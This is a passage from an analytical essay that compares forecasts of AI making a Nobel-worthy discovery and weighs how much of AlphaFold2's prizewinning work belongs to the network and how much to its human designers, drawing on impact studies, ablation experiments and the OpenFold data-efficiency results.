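| Median | December 2045 | June 2039 |
| Three quarters falls before | January 2141 | 2081 |
| Chance of no AI winner before 2200 | 18.7% | 13.6% |

The median forecast moved more than six years earlier in four months, while the number of forecasters grew by only two. With so few forecasters, a few changed forecasts can move the median a long way. In July, the middle half of the probability still spanned more than 50 years.

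Part of that spread may reflect the prizes' eligibility rules rather than AI's abilities. As Scientific American notes, only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible. An AI could win only if the Nobel institutions changed their rules or the committee mistook it for a person, as in Kitano's variant. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to make brilliant discoveries by 2030 and still give a date decades later for an AI winning a prize, or no date at all.

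The Manifold question avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether the work is worth a Nobel Prize, not on who wins one. Its creator ruled out obscure theorems and technical tasks such as managing nuclear fusion. AlphaFold2 is hard to classify under this rule because predicting a protein's structure from its sequence could count as a technical task, yet that work earned a Nobel Prize.

Before the Nobel was awarded, one trader noted that DeepMind had won a $3 million Breakthrough Prize for AlphaFold, and took this as a sign that the discovery was roughly worthy of a Nobel. Another thought AlphaFold might meet the milestone, especially AlphaFold3, because it predicts how proteins bind to other molecules.

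The market stood at 86%, which combines the chance that suitable work will exist by 2030 with the chance that the creator will accept it. A trader who thought AlphaFold2 had already done enough would be betting only on the creator's acceptance. The creator's short criterion includes nothing about autonomy, so a trader could reasonably expect a human-led project to count.

### Clark's and Rodriques's forecasts

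Jack Clark made his forecast in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026. News outlets reported it with small but important differences. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that AI would work with humans to make a "Nobel prize-winning discovery" within 12 months. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24, in *Avertismentul unui expert*, reported that AI would contribute to a discovery *worthy* of the prize. The headline of *Suosnivač Anthropica*, from the Croatian outlet tportal, said AI would bring someone a Nobel Prize within the year.

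The headline is the least plausible of the three versions, since even AlphaFold2's unusually quick prize came four years after CASP14. Under the first version, the discovery must happen by 20 May 2027, but the prize that confirms it could come in the 2030s or later. To check Clark's forecast next May, someone would have to judge whether a discovery is Nobel-worthy, and he does not seem to have named a judge.

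If AlphaFold2 already meets the assisted reading, Clark is predicting a repeat. A second Nobel-level discovery within a particular 12 months would still suggest that such discoveries were becoming common, whereas AlphaFold2 alone might be an isolated success on an unusually suitable problem. Clark may also have had general models such as Anthropic's Claude in mind, and the objection that AlphaFold2 is too narrow wouldn't apply to a discovery made with one. But none of the three reports includes the condition that the model be general.

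The forecast's main weakness is that it could come true too easily. Every year researchers make discoveries that later win Nobel Prizes, and more and more researchers use AI. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, told Times Higher Education that his laboratory gave ChatGPT a page and a half on the lab's crystal chemistry. Most of the suggestions were obvious, but a few were ones his team "would never have thought about". After three rounds of experiments, the team had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported. If work like this wins a prize, AI will have worked with humans on it, but it will be harder to establish that the AI was essential, because nobody can rerun the project without it.

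By mid-October 2026, five months into the twelve, no discovery had clearly fulfilled the forecast. In one prominent claim since the lecture, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, asks what such breakthroughs mean for scientific prizes and reports a whistleblower's dispute over the use of data. The problem belongs to mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, so a correct solution would be a remarkable achievement but would leave Clark's forecast open.

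For now, Clark still describes a role for people. In a lecture in Bangkok on 17 October, he described one human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, according to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). At Oxford, he had also listed science that advances without people among several larger changes that might come, and admitted that some of them sounded crazy.

Sam Rodriques's forecast of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, by contrast, is about a discovery that AI makes autonomously. In Scientific American, he describes three waves of AI in science, from assistants that do particular tasks for scientists to systems that work without them. He thinks the most likely fields are materials science and the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, where large problems remain unsolved and the need is great.

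The same article contains some evidence against him. Doug Downey and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The agents completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time, but they completed a whole project, from the first idea through an experiment to a full report, only 1% of the time.

Both figures can be true, because a project with 13 steps, each with an independent 70% chance of success, succeeds with probability 0.7^13, or about 1%. At 95% per step, the probability would be 0.95^13, or about 51%. This helps Rodriques's case, since a fairly modest gain in reliability could make a large difference to whole projects. Downey's results date from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show that 2030 is too soon. But finishing a report is much easier than making a Nobel-worthy discovery, and Rodriques offers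 little evidence about how AI will progress from one to the other.

King gives a much wider range. He told Ahart that AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was whether it would take 10 years or 50.

### The conditions compared

| Version | Significance | Autonomy | Generality | Who judges | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Turing Challenge | A flow of major discoveries, some worthy of a Nobel | High; the AI also chooses topics | Not specified | Not specified; in the disguised variant, the Nobel committee is fooled | 2050 |
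| Marcus–Brundage bet, ninth task | Nobel-calibre and paradigm-shifting | Little or no human involvement | No completely bespoke system | Agreed panel | End of 2027 |
| Prize for AlphaFold's creators | A Nobel Prize | None required | None required | Nobel committee | Before 2030; resolved yes |
| Prize for an AI | A Nobel Prize | Not specified, but the AI must be the winner | Not specified | Nobel committee | None; question runs to 2200 |
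| Major discovery by 2030 | Work worth a Nobel | Not specified | Not specified | The question's creator | 2030 |
| Clark's forecast | A Nobel-winning discovery | AI works with humans | Not specified | Nobody named | 20 May 2027 |
| Rodriques's forecast | A Nobel-worthy discovery | AI asks the questions and runs the experiments | Not specified | Nobody named | 2030 |

All seven versions set roughly the same standard of significance. The 2024 prize is good evidence that AlphaFold2 meets it, except perhaps for the new paradigm that Marcus and Brundage's bet requires and the continuous flow of discoveries that Kitano requires. The versions differ most on autonomy, and only the bet has an explicit rule about generality.

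These differences make the forecasts hard to compare. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a one-in-four chance that an AI would win a Nobel by late 2029, while the Manifold market on a major discovery by 2030 stood at 86%. The two groups could hold the same view of AI, because the questions have different requirements. Work directed by future researchers, as Hassabis and Jumper directed AlphaFold, could satisfy the Manifold question, but it would satisfy the Metaculus question only if the committee gave the prize to the AI itself.

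A made-up case shows how much the versions differ. Suppose that in early 2027 a biologist asks a general AI model why certain brain cells die in Parkinson's disease. The model reads the literature, proposes a cause that nobody had considered and designs an experiment to test it. The biologist's laboratory runs the experiment, the proposed cause turns out to be correct, and the biologist wins a Nobel Prize in 2034.

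Clark's forecast would have come true, though nobody could be sure for seven years. The Manifold question would probably resolve as yes if its creator recognised the work's importance by 2030. The Metaculus question about an AI winner would stay open because the biologist won. The panel for the bet would have to decide whether choosing the question and running the experiment counts as "little" human involvement. Kitano would place the model at his semi-autonomous stage because a person told it what to investigate, and he would still want to see more discoveries.

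## The view that AlphaFold meets the milestone

The view that AlphaFold meets the milestone has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form is that AI was essential to a Nobel-winning discovery, which is all the assisted reading requires. Times Higher Education takes this for granted, writing that AI has "of course" "already been involved" in such discoveries. The strong form is that Hassabis and Jumper built AlphaFold2, and AlphaFold2 itself made the discovery.

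The strong form of this view seems to belong mainly to forecasters and commentators, such as the Manifold traders who expected a Nobel for AlphaFold to settle the question they were betting on. The laureates Hassabis and Jumper are more modest in *AlphaFold* (2025), a review of the system's first five years, where they and their colleagues call AI "a powerful tool to advance science".

### The prize and Nordén's three tests

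The Nobel committee has already judged AlphaFold2 worthy of a prize. Anyone who thinks the work falls short has to argue that the committee made a mistake.

Committees can make mistakes, and this prize came early, amid great excitement about AI. One way to check the decision is to apply Bengt Nordén's three tests: whether a discovery is useful, has a rich impact and opens a door to further understanding.

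AlphaFold2 is useful to researchers. In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put about 365,000 predicted structures online, including almost all human proteins. A year later they expanded this free database to more than 200 million. Hassabis and colleagues report that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used it. These are the company's own figures, and some of those users may have looked up only one protein. In the same review, they say that obtaining the predicted structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. They seem to have allowed a year or more for each structure, which counts every prediction as equal to an experimental result.

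*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) gives an example of how biologists use AlphaFold's predictions. The biochemist Andrea Pauli studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found a protein called Bouncer on the surface of the egg and shown that fertilisation depends on it, but did not know how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. The team then proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, tested the idea experimentally, and published the results in *Cell* in 2024.

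The broadest attempt to measure AlphaFold2's impact comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced citations of three core AlphaFold papers. They found nearly 41,000 papers linked directly to these and about 640,000 linked through another paper, though their summary gives a lower total of 550,000. They compared the linked papers with ordinary structural biology and with research that built on other recent advances in the field, some of which used AI.

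Researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% above the baseline, and their structures tended to differ more from known ones. But they published only 2.5% more papers. Papers that built on AlphaFold2 received 28.9% more citations, similar to the gain for other leading advances, and were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles.

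Hassabis and colleagues call this analysis independent. The Innovation Growth Lab says it was commissioned to do the study and had support from Google DeepMind, but kept control of the methods and editorial decisions. More seriously, the study cannot establish cause and effect. It treats citing AlphaFold2 as a sign of using it, and laboratories that were already productive may have adopted it sooner.

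Part of the 45% to 49% probably comes from differences between the researchers who adopted AlphaFold2 and those who did not. Hill and Stein counted all new experimental protein structures in the PDB, whether or not the researchers had used AlphaFold2, and found that the rate hardly changed after July 2021. If AlphaFold2 had raised its users' output by nearly half, the total should have grown noticeably, unless there were few users or everyone else slowed down. Hill and Stein also cite work by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2.

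The way people solve structures has changed, even if the total has stayed flat. Before 2021, crystallographers who started from a similar known structure nearly always took it from the PDB. By early 2024, more than half of those who used this method on a protein with no close relative in the PDB, and who named their starting structure, had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

Hill and Stein have stronger evidence for Nordén's third test, opening a door. They studied 546,646 proteins from an expert-curated database. Only about 8% of proteins in the database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. Predictions added little for those proteins but were often the first structural information available for the rest. Hill and Stein could therefore compare how research on the two groups changed, excluding papers that mainly reported structures.

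Hill and Stein estimate that research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on already solved ones over the whole period after the release, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. For example, if papers on solved proteins fell from 100 a year to 90 while papers on unsolved ones rose from 20 to 22, the relative increase would be 1.1 / 0.9 − 1, or about 22%. Before the release, the two groups had followed similar trends. This is good evidence that AlphaFold2 drew biologists towards proteins they had neglected, although the paper has not been peer reviewed.

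Independent researchers have developed their own versions of AlphaFold3, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said there that a string of problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet", but he doubted that losing DeepMind's team would do serious harm, because other people were now doing the work.

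A critic could still question how much patients have gained. Nobel wanted his prizes to reward the greatest benefit to humankind, and much of the excitement about AlphaFold2 concerned new medicines. Hassabis and colleagues say that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research is on disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who used standard medical subject labels, found that only 9.4% of directly linked papers and 14.8% of the others were on disease, compared with about 24% for structural biology in general.

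Hill and Stein found no significant increase in tests of whether small molecules bind to the newly predicted proteins, an early step in drug research. However, their estimates were imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work private. Hill and Stein suspect that biologists first have to learn what these proteins do and how they contribute to disease.

AlphaFold's most direct route to a medicine is through Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI. The company raised $5 billion on 17 November 2026. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, describes it as still trying to get from AI models to medicines in the clinic. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced positive preclinical results on the same day and said its first programmes were moving towards clinical trials. According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, no one had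 yet taken any of its molecules, though the company hoped to begin human tests by the end of 2026.

Even a successful drug from Isomorphic Labs would provide little evidence about AlphaFold2, because the company now uses a later system. It claims that this system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules.

The lack of drugs is a weak objection, though. Hill and Stein put the usual time from target to approved drug at 10 to 15 years, and only five have passed since the release. Nordén's tests also don't require a medicine. Anfinsen won his prize for a finding about how proteins fold, and a tool that millions of scientists use is useful by any ordinary standard. AlphaFold2 passes all three tests, but they only measure how important a discovery is and can't establish who or what made it.

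### "The first real scientific breakthrough"

Åqvist, a member of the committee, described AlphaFold2 in an official document as "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence." The quotation is about as favorable to the strong form as any could be, because it appears to credit AI with the breakthrough, and "first" suggests that this had never happened before.

The first half of his sentence, however, credits the "neural network engineering" to Jumper, Hassabis and their coworkers. Both halves are about AlphaFold2's architecture, the way the network is put together. This affects how to read "of artificial intelligence", which could mean a breakthrough *by* an AI or a breakthrough *in the field of* AI, much as someone might call the jet engine a breakthrough of aeronautics.

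Only the second meaning, in which the phrase refers to the field, fits the whole sentence. Åqvist has just said that people designed the architecture, so it cannot be a breakthrough that an AI made. Read the second way, the sentence means that some AI researchers built something ingenious, and that this was the first time their field had produced a real advance in another science.

Supporters can reply that the prize was for predicting protein structures, and that an untrained network with the same architecture would predict nothing useful. Åqvist also goes on to discuss what the trained program learned. This is a fair point, but it relies on the evidence about learning rather than on the famous sentence. That sentence supports the weak form well, because it says that AI research led to a real scientific advance, but it gives very little support to the strong form.

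### What the network learned

One argument for this view is that nobody wrote down the rules by which AlphaFold2 turns a sequence into a shape. By contrast, David Baker's group gave Rosetta, the program behind his half of the prize, a formula for a protein's energy, with terms for the forces between nearby atoms, hydrogen bonds and the effect of the surrounding water. DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaFold2's network no such formula, so it had to learn during training how sequences relate to shapes. If the discovery was how to get from sequence to structure, then arguably the network found it before any person did.

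One objection is that the network may only match patterns it has seen in the PDB. Åqvist rejects this on the grounds that a typical protein has astronomically more possible shapes than there are arrangements of atoms in the archive. He thinks the network has probably learned something like a potential of mean force, a function that turns probabilities into energies. In its simplest form,

E = −kT ln P

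where P is the probability of an arrangement, T is the temperature and k is a constant of physics. Common arrangements have low energy and rare ones have high energy. If two kinds of atom are ten times as likely to be 4 Å apart as 6 Å apart, the energy at 4 Å is lower by kT × ln 10, or about 2.3 kT. DeepMind had built a function of this kind into AlphaFold1 by hand, using the distances its network predicted. Åqvist's suggestion is that AlphaFold2 learned one without anyone putting it there.

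His argument from numbers shows that AlphaFold2 does not simply look up whole structures. But the network could still build new shapes from familiar pieces without having learned physics, as Rosetta was designed to do with short fragments from the PDB.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested the idea more directly. They gave AlphaFold2 a protein's sequence and, as a template, one decoy, a computer-made candidate structure that could be nearly right or badly wrong. They left out the MSA, so the network had no evolutionary clues about which residues touch. If it had learned something like an energy function, it should still have been able to tell a good structure from a bad one.

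Roney and Ovchinnikov scored each decoy, or candidate structure, by AlphaFold2's confidence and by how closely its output matched the decoy. This ranked the decoys more accurately than earlier methods had. They concluded that AlphaFold2 has learned an approximate energy function, and that it needs the multiple sequence alignment (MSA) mainly to find the right region among the many possible shapes. Jumper and colleagues had suggested much the same about the MSA.

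Proteins that switch between two stable folds are a harder case. A complete energy function should have a low point for each fold. Chakravarty and Porter (2022), in *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching*, ran AlphaFold2 on 98 such proteins and compared five predictions for each with the two known structures. In 94% of cases, the prediction matched only one of the two folds. AlphaFold2 also assigned moderate to high confidence to 74% of the residues in the switching regions, so users would have had little indication from its scores that a second fold existed.

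The result is not decisive. AlphaFold2 gives one structure at a time, and its training rewarded it for matching the structure in the PDB, so it might have learned about both folds and output only the more likely one. But Chakravarty and Porter thought sophisticated pattern recognition explained the results better than physics did.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) found a similar weakness in AlphaFold3 and three comparable systems, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. They changed the amino acids in an enzyme's binding site for ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. In one test they removed the side chains that hold ATP in place, and in another they filled the pocket with bulky ones. ATP should no longer have bound there, but the systems often still put it in the same place, possibly because they had memorized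 where it usually binds. This is only indirect evidence against AlphaFold2, because AlphaFold2 does not predict where small molecules bind.

These experiments suggest that AlphaFold2 learned a useful approximation to the energy of a folded protein, which works best on structures similar to those it was trained on. Similarly, Scientific American describes an AI model that could predict a planet's orbit but could not reproduce the laws of physics behind it.

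Knowing a protein's shape can count as a discovery even without a new law of nature. Hill and Stein point out that several Nobel Prizes have gone to people who worked out a single protein structure, though those structures were unusually important and hard to get. A sceptic may say that a discovery should add to what people understand, and that a network whose rules nobody can read does not. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson take roughly this position, writing that AI of this type "does not generate new scientific knowledge" but can change the direction of research. That seems too strong, because nobody knew the structure of Tmem81 before AlphaFold2, and afterwards biologists had a good enough idea of it to design experiments.

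### The comparison with human scientists

People gave AlphaFold2 its problem and its data, and supporters of the strong form still have to account for that. Their best answer is that human laureates are also given a great deal. Hassabis and Jumper took on a question that Anfinsen's work had raised about half a century earlier. Åqvist writes that neither half of the 2024 prize would have been possible without the structural biologists who filled the PDB over several decades, and he traces Baker's key idea, building proteins from short fragments, to earlier work by Jones and Thirup. The three men won the prize anyway. If a person can inherit the question, the data and even the main idea and still make a Nobel-level discovery, it seems unfair to demand that an AI start from nothing.

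The usual reply is that a scientist who inherits a question still decides what to do with it. Baker had to see that fragments would help with his problem. Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize, told Times Higher Education that a truly creative scientist "has to recognise what is worthwhile and what isn't" and then show how it will change science. His example was Leif Erikson, who is said to have reached America almost 500 years before Columbus. The Vikings reported what they had found, but the world didn't change. AlphaFold2 falls further short of Hell's standard than Erikson did. It produced a structure for Tmem81 in the same way as it produced millions of others, and Pauli's team saw that this one might explain fertilisation.

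Omar Yaghi, another chemistry laureate, expects this kind of judgment to become more important. He told the same magazine that once AI can produce large numbers of results, asking the right questions will be "a lot more challenging than finding the answers".

Hell's standard is less convincing for problems whose importance everyone already knows. A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture gets credit for the proof, even though other people posed the problem and explained why it mattered. Protein structure prediction was such a problem. Biologists had wanted a solution for 50 years and CASP already had a way to test one, so solving it did not require the ability to spot what is worthwhile, as Hell's standard does.

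But the mathematician also decides how to attack the conjecture, and switches approaches when one fails. DeepMind's researchers made these decisions for AlphaFold, most clearly when they abandoned the design of AlphaFold1 after 2018. AlphaFold2 found rules that none of them could have written, but it did so through a training method they had chosen. A human colleague who contributed in the same way would deserve some of the credit, but few people would say he had made the discovery alone.

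## The view that people made the discovery and AlphaFold was their tool

One argument for giving AlphaFold2 less credit than a human colleague is that it was a tool. On this view, the committee rewarded a method of predicting protein structures, and people invented that method, so people made the prizewinning discovery. Jenna Ahart comes close to this view in the *Nature* feature that Scientific American reprinted, where she distinguishes advances made by AI from the advances behind AI systems, which the 2024 awards honoured.

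The prize seems to have been for a method, since the Academy's citation, "for protein structure prediction", names an ability and not any particular structure. AlphaFold2 produced the structure of Tmem81, for example, but nobody won a prize for that structure.

It is harder to show that people invented the whole method. DeepMind's researchers designed the network and the training procedure, but nobody chose the connection strengths that the network learned.

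### Prizes for other methods

Several Nobel Prizes have gone to people who invented a method that others then used to make discoveries. Kary Mullis shared the 1993 chemistry prize for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA. A machine heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that an enzyme can build a new partner for each strand. Each cycle can double the amount, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. People credit Mullis with inventing PCR and biologists with what they discover using it, but they don't credit the machine with either.

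Credit for AlphaFold2 can follow the same pattern. Hassabis, Jumper and their team get credit for a way of predicting protein structures, and Andrea Pauli's team gets credit for showing how sperm and egg recognise each other in zebrafish, which leaves no discovery to credit to the program.

PCR is a poor match for AlphaFold2 in one respect, because it gives the biologist more DNA rather than an answer. Cryo-electron microscopy, for which Jacques Dubochet, Joachim Frank and Richard Henderson won the 2017 chemistry prize, is closer. Researchers freeze a thin layer of protein solution and take many faint pictures of the molecules, which lie at different angles. A computer program combines the pictures into a three-dimensional map, and the researchers fit the atoms into it. The result is a protein structure, much like AlphaFold2's output, and a computer does much of the work.

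Every such map, however, comes from measurements of the protein in question, whereas AlphaFold2 works from the protein's sequence, related sequences and what it learned from the structures of other proteins. Poor microscope pictures usually produce a blurred map, so researchers can see that something is wrong. AlphaFold2 can give a sharp, high-confidence structure for a protein that also folds in another way. An instrument extends what people can observe, but AlphaFold2 does something more like reasoning from past cases, which scientists used to do themselves.

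A comparison with the 2026 medicine prize helps the tool view more. Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won it for "discoveries concerning light-gated ion channels and optogenetics", as Prothom Alo's *American Deisseroth, Germans Hegemann and Nagel win 2026 Nobel medicine prize* (2026) reports. Optogenetics lets researchers switch individual nerve cells on or off in a living brain. It relies on channels, proteins in a cell's surface that open when light strikes them, and the channels that launched the field came from green algae. Although evolution produced these channels, people credit the discovery to the laureates, who worked out what the channels do and how to use them.

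So a method can depend on a part that no person designed and still belong to the people who put it to use. This is a fair answer to the objection that AlphaFold2 can't be a human invention because nobody wrote its rules. But algae use their channels to respond to light, and someone had to see that the channels could be useful in neuroscience. DeepMind, by contrast, trained AlphaFold2 on the problem the prize was for, and the training produced all or most of the solution rather than a raw material that a person could turn into one.

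AlphaFold2's makers also understand it less well than the makers of most instruments understand theirs. Mullis could explain why each PCR cycle doubles the DNA. *Starting at Go*, an essay on the success of machine learning in structure prediction, points out that engineers know every part of AlphaFold2's network but may never fully understand how it works. To find out, DeepMind's researchers had to experiment on the network, somewhat as neuroscientists study a brain by seeing what an animal can no longer do after an injury.

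None of this makes AlphaFold2 a scientist, but calling it a tool does little to settle who did the work. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis calls even artificial general intelligence, which could do everything a human scientist does, "the ultimate general-purpose tool." It is more useful to look at who did each part of the project.

### How the team got from AlphaFold1 to AlphaFold2

DeepMind picked a problem that was unusually well prepared. In his lecture *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) lists what makes a problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein structure prediction had far too many possible shapes to check one by one, a trusted blind test in CASP, and about 170,000 experimental structures. Hassabis also says the team needed to reach an average error of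 1 Å or less, because experimenters would have little use for less accurate predictions.

According to Jumper (2024), in *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, the team decided after AlphaFold1 to spend time predicting structures without evolutionary information, their best source of clues. They wanted to learn how to build physics into a network. The decision also forced them to throw away systems they had tuned very carefully.

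Around October 2018, the researchers fed AlphaFold1's predicted distances into an early version of the structure module. The combination scored about 2 GDT points worse than the published AlphaFold1. Despite the lower score, they took the result as strong evidence that a network could learn to produce atomic positions directly, and they kept going.

They then started again on the evolutionary data. They trained networks to fill in hidden entries in the MSA, using attention that alternates between working within each sequence and across sequences. This outperformed their earlier work almost immediately. Jumper attributes the improvement to the network's operations now matching the scientific problem. Next the team joined the new MSA network to the structure module, built more physics and biology into the blocks, and added self-distillation and the confidence measures.

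Jumper had the right background for this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper lists him as a co-author of the 2010 paper on simulations in which Shaw's group folded several small proteins. In a talk at Stockholm University, he described AlphaFold2 as a "co-evolutionary process" that drew on biology, chemistry, physics and computer science, according to the university's report.

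These accounts come from the laureates, who may overrate their own design. But Mohammed AlQuraishi, an expert outside DeepMind who works on the same problem and reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper before publication, was at least as impressed. He wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that the system contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers. He thought academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to achieve the same result. He also stressed that many of the ideas had nothing to do with computing power, so a rival could not have matched the result just by using more processors.

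The table divides the work into eight stages. Its last column includes both what training produced and what the finished program did.

| Stage | What people did | What AlphaFold2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Anfinsen's work raised it; Hassabis saw that it suited AI | Nothing |
| Gathering data | Experimenters filled the PDB; the AlphaFold2 team built a database of 2.2 billion protein sequences | Predicted structures that DeepMind reused as training data |
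| Defining success | CASP's organisers set the blind test; DeepMind wrote the formula for the training error | Nothing |
| Designing the network | DeepMind's researchers, over about two years | Nothing |
| Training | DeepMind chose the examples, the tasks and the schedule | Acquired the rules that connect sequences to structures |
| Predicting | Researchers ran the program and intervened in a few cases | Produced the structures |
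| Checking | CASP's assessors and experimenters compared predictions with laboratory results | Estimated its own errors |
| Judging importance | Biologists, CASP's organisers and the Nobel committee | Nothing |

Each stage should be weighed by how much the discovery depended on it, not counted as one row. The row count changes with how the work is divided. Splitting the design into five stages would make the project look more human, while splitting the predictions into 200 million would make it look almost entirely automatic. AlphaFold2 did most of the training and predicting, which produced the structures.

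People did very little at the prediction stage. CASP has a server category for fully automated programs, which must return predictions within 72 hours, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. AlphaFold2 usually took less than a day and needed only one researcher to run it, on a weekly rota.

One intervention involved the viral protein ORF8. The first search found only 19 sequences for the multiple sequence alignment, and AlphaFold2's confidence scores were low. The researchers searched other databases and found five more sequences. They also built an experimental version of the network that could predict several shapes, and ranked the results mostly by AlphaFold2's own confidence scores. Published evidence that ORF8 has nine beta strands gave them some reassurance about the ranking.

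This took skill, but it made little difference to CASP14 as a whole. Jumper and colleagues calculate that their interventions raised the average score by 1.14 points over the automated system as it was when each protein was released. When they reran every protein with the system they had at the end of the competition, the gain from the interventions fell to 0.01 points. By then they hardly needed to intervene in predictions, because they had built what they learned from the failures into the training.

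People mattered more in checking the results. During an online meeting in August 2020, the assessor Nick Grishin said of the AlphaFold2 group, which was then anonymous, that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes how researchers who heard this entered another protein as a target, a membrane receptor from a single-celled organism. AlphaFold2's model scored around 80 and the next best groups' models around 55. AlphaFold2 could give a confidence score, but it could not have convinced Grishin that the group hadn't cheated.

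Sometimes AlphaFold2's predictions led experimenters to correct their own results. In one CASP14 case, an experimental structure seemed to contradict AlphaFold2's model. The experimenters reanalysed their laboratory data in light of the model, and their new structure scored 89 on the GDT scale when compared with it. Most instruments do not reveal that their users have misread another instrument, but people still did the reanalysis.

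### What happens when researchers remove parts of the design

If people's ideas made AlphaFold2 work, taking those ideas out should make it worse. Jumper and colleagues ran this kind of test, called an ablation experiment, by training altered versions of the network and comparing them with the average of three standard versions. They used one set of 87 protein domains from CASP14 and another of 2,261 newer protein chains from the PDB that had little resemblance to known structures.

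The paper charts these losses but gives no figures for them in the text. The clearest overall result is that no single idea explains AlphaFold2's accuracy. In his Nobel lecture, Jumper addressed which parts mattered with a slide that read "All of it" and listed nine more ideas he had no time to describe.

Some parts of AlphaFold2 matter less than their reputation suggests. The structure module uses a special form of attention that takes account of where the residues are in space. AlQuraishi was struck that AlphaFold2 performed almost as well without this attention, provided the network could still recycle its output. The network also works with either one of its two ways of applying the triangle rule to the pair table, but it is more accurate with both. Templates add little unless the MSA contains very few sequences.

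The paper does give numbers for the sequence databases, and they show why it is so hard to give each part a share. Besides removing the two large environmental databases together, Jumper and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| What they removed | Fall in average GDT score |
|---|---|
| BFD, the database the team had built | 0.4 |
| MGnify, a public database of environmental sequences | 0.7 |
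| Both | 6.1 |

The separate losses add up to 1.1 points, but removing both databases loses more than five times as much. Either database can supply most of what the other does, so someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters much. *Starting at Go* describes the network's mechanisms as contributing in a way that "largely sums up to the whole", but AlQuraishi's observation about attention and recycling suggests that at least some of them overlap, as the databases do.

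The ablations partly support the tool view. They show that AlphaFold2 owes its accuracy to many separate human inventions, not to a large computer and a lot of data. But they can't show how much of the discovery was human, because the researchers trained every altered network too. The experiments therefore compare human designs with each other, not people's contribution with the network's.

### Jumper's 1% claim

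Jumper made a bolder claim about the design in a 2025 talk. Everyone in the field had the same PDB, he said, so better data can't explain AlphaFold2's lead. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50 year biology challenge* (2025) adds that an outside group trained AlphaFold2 on 1% of the data and still beat AlphaFold1 trained on all of it. It describes this as a roughly hundredfold improvement in data efficiency.

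The experiment appears to be one that Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues reported in *OpenFold* (2024). AlQuraishi, the reviewer, was the last author. DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold2 but not for training it, so the group wrote their own version, OpenFold, and trained it from scratch to match AlphaFold2's accuracy. They then trained new copies on random samples of the roughly 132,000 protein chains in the full training set.

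They measured accuracy with lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby residues match the experimental structure. Trained on all the data, the network reached 0.83. With 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the data, it passed 0.81. With 1,000 chains, or 0.76%, it reached 0.64, slightly above AlphaFold1's median of 0.62 at CASP13.

Jumper's claim is therefore about right, but "rivals" would be safer than "beats". A lead of 0.02 is small, and the two scores come from different proteins. OpenFold's test used nearly 200 structures from late 2021 and early 2022, and any difference in difficulty between these and the CASP13 set may have changed the score by more than 0.02. OpenFold also had newer sequence databases to search. But Ahdritz and colleagues trained the small models only briefly and without self-distillation, which put the new design at some disadvantage.

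The 1% figure refers only to structures, not sequences, and the network trained on 1,000 chains still had MSAs to work from. The hundredfold improvement depends on the size of AlphaFold1's training set. Ahdritz and colleagues say it had more than 100,000 chains, but *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* gives roughly 29,000 proteins, probably because it counts near-duplicates differently. With 29,000, the improvement is about 29-fold, which is still very large for two years' work.

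Ahdritz and colleagues also tested how well the design coped when kinds of protein were missing from its training data. They trained one network almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Each scored around 0.7 or higher on proteins that contain both helices and sheets. But a network trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. The experimenters who filled the PDB therefore helped by providing a variety of structures as well as a large number of them.

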